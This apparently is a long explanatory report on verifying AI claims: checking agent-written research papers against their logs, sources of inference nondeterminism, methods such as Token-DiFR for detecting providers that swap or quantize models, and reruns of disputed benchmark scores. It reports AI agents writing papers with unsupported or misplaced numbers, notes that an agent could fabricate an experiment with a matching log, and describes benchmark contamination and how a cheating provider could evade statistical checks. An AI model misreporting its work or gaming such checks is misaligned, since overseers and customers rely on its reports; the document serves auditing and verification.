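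The count of 114 failures depends partly on the pass mark and more on the choice of judge. A submission failed if it missed a single integrity criterion, but 104 would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90 per cent of the criteria. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own 15, which came out best. Lee and colleagues compared its grading with the views of the scientists who had set the problems, but asked them about the quality of the research, not about whether the papers matched the logs. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed 6. Both judges found OpenAI's agents the most reliable and failed more than half of the sample, so the broad finding is better supported than the exact count.

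Alfaqeeh and colleagues also asked where the unsupported numbers came from. They checked 256 numbers by hand and found 53 results that the records didn't support. Of these, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, one paper reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many of a certain quantum operation, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that about 81 per cent of unsupported numbers are misplaced in this way and that the rest have no source in the files.

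This defeats the obvious automatic check, which is to search the files for each number in the paper. In their samples, that search accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. They wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it could certify only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were properly supported. As with the notebooks, a check often fails because of the state of the records, so a failure doesn't show that the result is wrong.

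Comparing a paper with its logs takes much less work than repeating the experiments, but the agent, which is the prover here, also wrote the logs. One agent, Claude Opus 4.8, hashed the plan for its experiments and later confirmed that the hash still matched. That would catch an accidental change, but it isn't a commitment, because the agent kept both the plan and the hash and could have replaced them together. An agent that invented an experiment and wrote a consistent log for it could also pass this comparison, unless somebody reran the experiment.

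## Why do AI models give different outputs when rerun, and what counts as a match?

A rebuilt program either matches the original bit for bit or it doesn't. A rerun of an AI model is harder to judge, because a language model will often give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. Engineers call this nondeterminism. A careless or dishonest company can use it to excuse almost any mismatch, so a verifier needs to know how much correctly performed runs vary before drawing conclusions from a difference.

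### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the program always takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

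Random draws are easy to remove as a source of variation. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, so a second run with the same seed draws the same numbers. Greedy decoding draws no random numbers, but its outputs still differ between runs because the logits change slightly.

The reason is rounding. Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

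(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230 + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,230 + 8 = 1,240

In the first line, the computer rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, losing a 4, and then does the same again. In the second line, the two 4s add up to enough to survive the rounding. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, gives eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

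If a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, it gets the same result every time, down to the last bit. The small programs that do a model's arithmetic, called kernels, add in a fixed order when they get exactly the same job. Many engineers had blamed the chips for changing the order, because a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and the total would vary if it added the results in whichever order they finished. Horace He argues that this is the wrong explanation for language models.

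But the server handles many users' requests together in a batch, so the job changes with the number of people using it. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each of the chip's cores whole sums. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. The last digits of one user's logits therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the user can't see or recreate.

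A verifier who uses different equipment adds more variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that kernels differ between GPU models and software versions. It also describes a problem with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. An expert may be able to process only a limited number of tokens from a batch, so other users' requests can affect which experts handle a token. That can change the logits by much more than rounding does.

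A tiny change in the logits usually doesn't affect the text, because one token scores well above the rest. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different word. Horace He gave Alibaba's large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a mismatch between two runs doesn't mean that either is wrong.

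### What identical outputs cost

Horace He solved this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The hardest part was attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 another. He fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 numbers always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

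They were also slower. A test job with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62 per cent longer. Later that month the developers of SGLang, a free inference engine (a program that runs trained models for users), reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent with two of the three sets of attention kernels they tried, and of 45 to 55 per cent with the third. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode also works at temperatures above 0 if the user supplies a seed. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and used it to repeat a training run exactly.

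Support has since widened. An earlier release of vLLM, another popular engine, needed recent NVIDIA chips, but by late November 2026 its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, listed chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. The tested models include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which SGLang's first version couldn't handle. According to the documentation, the feature is still in beta and may slow the engine down. Users would also be wise to test it on their own machines. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested vLLM's first version on small models and found that none was batch-invariant, though it didn't test the model that vLLM's developers had used.

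Even a perfect batch-invariant engine gives identical outputs only on the same type of chip with the same software. On another type of GPU, it may give a different answer, which it will then repeat on every rerun. Exact matching therefore suits a company checking its own servers, or two parties who have agreed on the equipment beforehand. It is much less useful to a customer comparing several companies that each run a model in their own way.

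### Faults that looked like noise

Two episodes in 2025 showed how easily real faults can hide in this variation. The first involved Anthropic, whose Claude models gave worse answers for parts of August and early September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August.
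- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- Around the same time, an update to the sampling code exposed a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

The compiler bug was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, and it could come or go depending on whether debugging tools were on. The first complaints looked like the usual mix of user feedback. Anthropic's benchmark tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers couldn't check this by rerunning their requests on a trusted copy of Claude, because Anthropic keeps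 the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, and other companies sell access to it. Users complained that some of these providers ran it badly. Moonshot responded with a test that sends 4,000 requests to each provider and measures how often K2 calls a tool, such as a search program, in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some providers scored only 61 to 72 per cent in early results. In November 2025, Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gave the provider Nebius 51 per cent for a version of K2 released that September.

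Even Moonshot's own service, when run repeatedly, matched itself only 84 per cent of the time on average for that version, and 76 per cent for a newer one, K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 80 and 73 per cent. Nebius fell far short, but NovitaAI's 72.2 per cent for K2 Thinking was just below the mark and is weak evidence about its quality.

A low score isn't evidence of cheating, either. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls from a test in which Moonshot's service made more than 1,200, mainly because vLLM left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply. After several fixes, the count rose to 1,007. In 2026, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributed many of the odd results that users had reported to wrong sampling settings, but also found widespread differences between providers. Moonshot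 competes with the companies it grades, and it treats its own service's output as the right answer, so any fault in that service would count against everyone else.

### Three standards of match

A verifier can require a rerun to match the original output bit for bit, to come within a set tolerance of it, or to follow the same statistical distribution. The choice of standard affects what a cheat can change without being caught.

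| Standard | What the verifier needs | What a cheat can get away with |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | The weights, the same software and type of chip, and a fixed order of addition | Cheating on requests that nobody reruns; blaming noise for mismatches if the equipment differs |
| Closeness within a tolerance | The weights, the sampling method, and honest runs for comparison | Any change with a smaller effect than honest variation |
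| Same distribution | Many outputs from the service and from a trusted copy | Changes that leave the measured statistics alone; swapping one plausible answer for another |

The strictest standard for a match is identical bits, but the result depends on which bits the verifier compares. Companies can save money through quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, models quantized to 4 bits still chose the same token as the original 92 to 93 per cent of the time. If the mismatches fell at random, nearly half of all ten-token answers would be identical to the original's. A verifier who compared only short answers would therefore often miss a quantized model that comparing logits would expose.

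The distribution standard can show that a service behaves like the advertised model on average, but it can't settle a dispute over one answer. A dishonest provider may also be able to adjust the average. Karvonen and colleagues tried this against a simple test called cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are under the trusted model. Quantized models tend to choose less probable tokens, so the researchers lowered a quantized model's temperature until its average was back to normal. The test then did little better than guessing.

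### How Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues designed a method called Token-DiFR to make the tolerance as tight as possible without requiring identical bits. The provider is the prover, and it claims to have run a certain model at a certain precision, with stated sampling settings and a seed that the verifier also knows. The verifier has a trusted copy of the model and checks the claim in five steps:

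1. Feed the prompt and the provider's whole answer into the trusted copy, and compute the logits at every position. This takes a single pass, which often handles tokens three to five times as fast as writing them would.
2. At each position, use the shared seed to draw a random number *g* for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers follow a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution.
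3. Calculate *z* = *ℓ* + *T* × *g* for every token, where *ℓ* is its logit and *T* is the temperature. The token with the highest *z* is the one that the provider should have chosen.
4. Subtract the *z* of the provider's actual token from the highest *z*. The difference is the token's score, up to a fixed maximum that stops a few extreme values from dominating.
5. Average the scores of many tokens, and flag the provider if the average is above a threshold.

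Many inference engines already sample by adding Gumbel noise in this way, because each token then has the highest *z* exactly as often as its probability requires. The verifier therefore repeats the provider's own draw. The trusted copy uses the provider's text at every position, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the comparisons after it.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the next word is Feynman's birthplace. "Queens" has a logit of 5.0 and a random draw of 0.3, for a total of 5.3. "New" has a logit of 4.2 and a random draw of 1.0, for a total of 5.2. The verifier expects "Queens" because its total is higher. If the provider wrote "New", the score is only 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider wrote a word with a total of 2.1, the score is 3.2, which rounding would rarely produce. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that "New" was a fairly likely word,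 and could not object to it.

The verifier sets the threshold by calibration. It runs the advertised model honestly on trusted hardware, including every type of chip and setup it will accept, and scores the results in the same way. It then chooses a threshold that honest batches of tokens seldom exceed. Karvonen and colleagues allowed at most 1 per cent of honest batches to trigger a false alarm. Moonshot similarly measured how consistent its own service was before choosing a pass mark.

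### What it catches and what it misses

The researchers tested three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts. They varied the GPUs and software to imitate honest providers, then introduced faults one at a time. In most honest setups, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The exceptions all involved the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Its match rate fell to 97 per cent on an older type of GPU and to 95 per cent with a different inference program.

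They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for a coin toss. For 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC passed 0.999 with 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. The table gives a stricter version of the AUC for the same model, counting only detections that keep false alarms below 1 per cent.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
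|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model quantized to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention data quantized to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method therefore catches larger shortcuts quickly and smaller ones slowly. It missed the change in temperature and a simulated bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random 1 per cent of the time. Both failures occurred when the verifier accepted several types of GPU as honest, which widened the tolerance. They disappeared when the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider. Giving more weight to rare, large scores also exposed the simulated bug, and plain cross-entropy caught both faults, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several tests together.

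However, a verifier that matches the provider's equipment can also reproduce its faults, a problem known as common-mode failure. Anthropic's engineers found that the operation behind their compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. A verifier with the same TPUs and compiler might have lost the same tokens and reported a match. One with different hardware might have exposed the bug, but would have had to accept more noise.

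Somebody also has to decide what counts as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, HuggingFace's widely used program had an average score of 0.06 while running the correct model at full precision. The 4-bit model averaged 0.05, leaving out tokens that the verifier's settings ruled out entirely. Those tokens were more common with the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues decided that the HuggingFace results differed too much to count as noise and left them out of their main calibration. That was reasonable, but a provider who used HuggingFace in good faith would have failed the test.

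The researchers had the same difficulty in November 2025, when they checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to be using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the gap and did not necessarily make their setup worse.

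They ran this check at temperature 0, which needs no seed. A dishonest provider could exploit that by running the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to accept a seed from the customer and disclose its sampling method. The verifier also needs the weights, so outsiders can't use Token-DiFR on Claude or any other closed model, but the model's owner can use it to check its own servers.

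If a provider cooperates further, the companion method Activation-DiFR can compare compressed records of the model's internal calculations and detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But it shows only that the right model processed the text, because a provider could generate the text some other way and then run it through that model to produce the record.

### Checking without the weights

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2024, uses the distribution standard. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the verifier collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted source, then runs a statistical test to see whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The verifier needs no weights, logits or seeds, so the method works on a service that reveals only its answers. For a closed model, however, the trusted samples may have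 to come from the company under suspicion. The method also needs many samples, and tests of this kind can miss subtle changes. A similar test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a tolerance but lets the company keep its weights secret. The company first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model, then commits to its logits as it answers requests. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and afterwards asks the company to prove how far its logits were from those of the committed model. The proof is cryptographic or comes from secure hardware, so the auditor never sees the weights. Proofs take a lot of computation, but the auditor needs them for only a few requests. If a company cheats on 10 per cent of requests and each cheated answer has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, about 3,000 checks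 will expose it with 95 per cent probability. As with a sample of ballots, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of requests. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the method slowed the server by about 1 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the company wants to save money or overcharge, that it cheats on at least a tenth of requests, and that it can't tell the auditor from a customer. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that is cutting costs, but they don't cover someone who tampers with a few answers on one subject or for one customer, because 3,000 random checks would probably miss those answers.

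## What happens when outsiders rerun a disputed AI evaluation?

Customers compare a provider's tokens with those of a trusted copy to find out which model produced them, but most public arguments about AI models are about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. A score is usually the percentage of questions or tasks that the model gets right. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and outsiders then run the tests themselves. If the outsiders get a different number, the company may have published a false one, or the two sides may have run different tests under the same name. The second explanation accounts for much of what people argued about in 2026.

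### What goes into a score

An AI model's score depends on the questions, the model version, the computing power allowed per question, and the harness (the prompts, tools, settings and scoring code used in the test). A rerun has to keep all of these the same, and any of them can change without the tester noticing.

Two runs of the same benchmark can use different questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source software, and a program tests the code a model writes to solve them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, OpenAI once tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems because it had trouble running the rest. According to *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

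Outsiders usually reach a model through a company's servers. Epoch found that some providers of open-weight models cut answers short or returned nothing. In one case, the setting for how much a model should reason was not passed from a reselling service to Amazon's servers, so the model performed the same at all three levels. That setting can affect a score more than the size of the model does. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model scored 37.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at low reasoning effort and 60.7 per cent at high effort, while the larger one scored 47.9 per cent at low effort.

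Even simple harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model, differ from one another. Epoch found that four popular ones presented GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, in four different wordings, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. The harness matters more when a model works as an agent and needs tools. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent. According to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), the paper that introduced SWE-bench doesn't specify an agent harness, so each company has to choose one.

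Scoring code can fail without the final score showing it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe their own program for finding which option a model had chosen in each answer. The program could identify the choice in only 44 per cent of the answers and marked the rest wrong. Rerunning it would have produced a similar score without revealing the fault.

### How far apart two honest runs can be

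Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of GPQA Diamond right. If we treat the 198 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

When two independent runs each have an error of this size, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or 4.0 points. Two runs of the same model would then differ by 5 points or more about one time in five, and by almost 8 points or more about one time in twenty. Epoch found a similar spread when it ran the test on an open-weight model with different prompts and temperatures. The averages ran from 74 to 80 per cent, and Epoch could not distinguish the differences from chance.

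This calculation ignores the fact that both runs used the same questions. A tester who has every answer from both runs can count the questions on which one run was right and the other wrong. The table shows two invented cases with identical scores.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs right | 123 | 146 |
| Only the first run right | 35 | 12 |
| Only the second run right | 25 | 2 |
| Both runs wrong | 15 | 38 |
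| Scores of the two runs | 79.8% and 74.7% | 79.8% and 74.7% |
| Chance of so uneven a split between equally good runs | 25% | 1.3% |

If the two runs are equally good, each disagreement between them is like a coin toss. Sixty tosses often split 35 to 25, but 14 tosses rarely split 12 to 2, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference in the first case and fairly strong evidence in the second. Li and colleagues list failing to pair the runs' answers question by question among the mistakes they found in their own audit. This mistake makes the error bars too wide, so an auditor can dismiss a real difference as noise. The paired test needs a record of every answer, so it can't be run from a published percentage alone.

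### Reruns that matched

Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its reruns for eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's rerun | Standard error of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
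| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

(Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed.)

No gap is larger than one standard error, and the developers' figures are on average only 0.7 points higher, so a general habit of gross exaggeration on this test is unlikely. Epoch's method flags a typical model only if the developer's figure is more than about 5 points away from the rerun, so a company that had added 3 points would probably have passed. The comparison also covers only one model per company and one benchmark. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's results by testing an internal version instead of the public one. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist,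 later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap in the developer's favour in Epoch's table, but 2.8 points is too small a gap to show whether Meta inflated that figure.

Agent tests are much harder to repeat. OpenAI reported a score of 62.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for gpt-oss-120b, but the benchmark's public leaderboard gave it 26 per cent. Borislav Mavrin suspected that the harness caused the gap, because OpenAI had disclosed neither its harness nor most of the tools it gave the model. The leaderboard's logs showed 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the leaderboard's harness did not have. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) treats such calls as traces of the model's training. Mavrin gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b tasks without defining any tools and recorded which ones it tried to use. When he asked it to list its tools, it listed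 more than 170, most of them invented, so he kept only those it also called in practice. He then built a harness around those tools and the message format that OpenAI had used in training.

With this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at high effort and 53.3 per cent at medium effort, compared with OpenAI's figures of 60.7 and 53.2. On a mathematics test it scored 91.7 per cent, compared with OpenAI's 90.4. Unlike Georgia's ballot counters, who had not seen the batch totals, Mavrin knew OpenAI's scores before he started. He also retried problems in which the model ran out of room for its text, and OpenAI may not have done that. But one harness would be unlikely to come this close to all three scores by luck, so the results are good evidence that OpenAI's figures were genuine.

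A well-built harness seems to recover most published scores for agents. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that a single harness matched the published score, within the margin of error, for 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. Mismatches are difficult to interpret. *OpenThoughts-Agent* reports a score of 44 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for a model whose developers had reported 62.4 per cent. The rerun used the same settings and a harness configuration obtained from the developers, but the full harness wasn't public and the rerun covered only 100 of the 500 problems. Chance would rarely produce an 18-point gap, but a harder set of 100 problems or some difference in the harness might, and nobody could rule those out without the original software.

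### Claude Fable 5 and the substitute model

In 2026, testers of Claude Fable 5 could not always tell which model had answered them. Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal for these prompts, and could count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the different ways they handled this.

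Vals AI, a testing company, published scores for both ways of handling the questions Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 came second with 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered those questions, and 94th with 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as wrong, a difference of about 75 of the 198 questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the choice hardly mattered (75.14 against 74.92 per cent), because few of those tasks set off the classifiers. Another company, Artificial Analysis, blended the two models' answers and ranked Fable 5 first. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separately reported the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. It passed 22.8 per cent of those, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8 and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8.

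Anthropic describes the screening as a safety measure, but the testers complained that it stopped them from measuring the model. Both figures are correct. The 93 per cent is what customers get if they accept a substitute, and the 56 per cent is what they get if they don't. Neither measures how good Fable 5 is at science, because the classifiers stopped the questions before they reached it. OpenAI had the same problem when it compared its own models with Claude. According to the footnotes to *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page from September 2026, OpenAI left the Fable models out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions, let Opus 5 answer for Fable 5.1 in a health test, and used scores from Mythos in two others.

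A later rerun might not settle such a disagreement either, since Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Anthropic also kept all prompts for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, declined to give Fable 5 its verified tests. Doing so would have meant trusting Anthropic with the secret questions that make the tests useful.

### GPT-6 Astra's changing figures

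OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and restored it the same afternoon with different numbers. Forlini found the changes by comparing copies saved by an internet archive. OpenAI had made no commitment to its figures, but the archived copies partly served the purpose of one by making the changes detectable.

| Figure | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | 4 September | Later version |
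|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

(GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous model. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

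OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the page to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on evaluations at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes because the model, the harness and the grading often change until launch. He wants companies to state what they changed whenever they revise a score.

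All five figures in the table ended up where they had started, which doesn't look like a successful attempt to inflate them. The temporary changes to the mathematics scores made Astra's lead look bigger, but OpenAI kept other edits that raised two Claude models' results on a health test. The mathematics scores are also very noisy. Percentages such as 97.6, 87.8 and 73.2 fit a test of only 41 problems, where Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8 to 78 would be a difference of four problems.

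Sol's two ExploitBench scores, 11.5 and 5.5 per cent, measure different things. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code. OpenAI first said that the 11.5 per cent came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. It later restored the 5.5 per cent, with a footnote attributing the low score to a limit of 300 turns that real customers wouldn't face. Astra's hallucination rate most needs an outside check, since the figure halved and then doubled within about a day. But the benchmark is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't rerun it to settle the dispute. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that the company's technical report on Astra doesn't even give the number of test items.

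### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

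ARC Prize replied that it leaves out settings specific to one company to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. When Astra came out in September, the foundation ran it with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the provider adapter uses the developer's own memory features. By December, ARC Prize had results from both harnesses for several models. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

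| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure given |

Both columns are genuine results measured by the same organisation. ARC Prize says the standard harness shows how models compare through one minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Memory made a large difference. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when the model's reasoning effort was set to "none".

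OpenAI's launch page misleadingly compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. A footnote mentioned that Astra had used a different one. The technology site TNW had repeated the comparison in its own coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

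OpenAI is right that customers learn little from a test that deletes a model's reasoning if the product they use keeps it. ARC Prize is also right that, for ranking models, scores from harnesses that each developer tunes for itself mix the quality of the model with the quality of the tuning. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. The standard harness isn't perfectly neutral either, since it rewards models that write good notes. ARC Prize decided to keep both kinds of harness, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels results by harness.

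### Faults that a faithful rerun repeats

If a model's training data included the test questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination, the model may score well from memory. Even a careful rerun under the original conditions will give the same high score.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives evidence that models had trained on some of the benchmark's problems. The problems come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had one model prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

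Testers can expose contamination by writing new questions, which turns a re-execution into an independent reproduction with new data. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Astra scored 100 per cent on the original version but 39 per cent on the version with flaws from June to August 2026, and Sol fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. A tester would need old and new questions of equal difficulty to separate the two causes.

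Rerunning an evaluation also doesn't fix a wrong answer key. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct code for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. Others checked for features that the task hadn't asked for. A model working only from the task description can fail such a problem every time, while one that remembers the original fix can pass it, so contamination helps most on the problems with the worst tests.

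Older tests have plainer mistakes, such as wrong answer keys. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Checking for unanimous disagreement with the key is useful but misses many errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and all 12 models' answers differed from the original key on only 34 of those.

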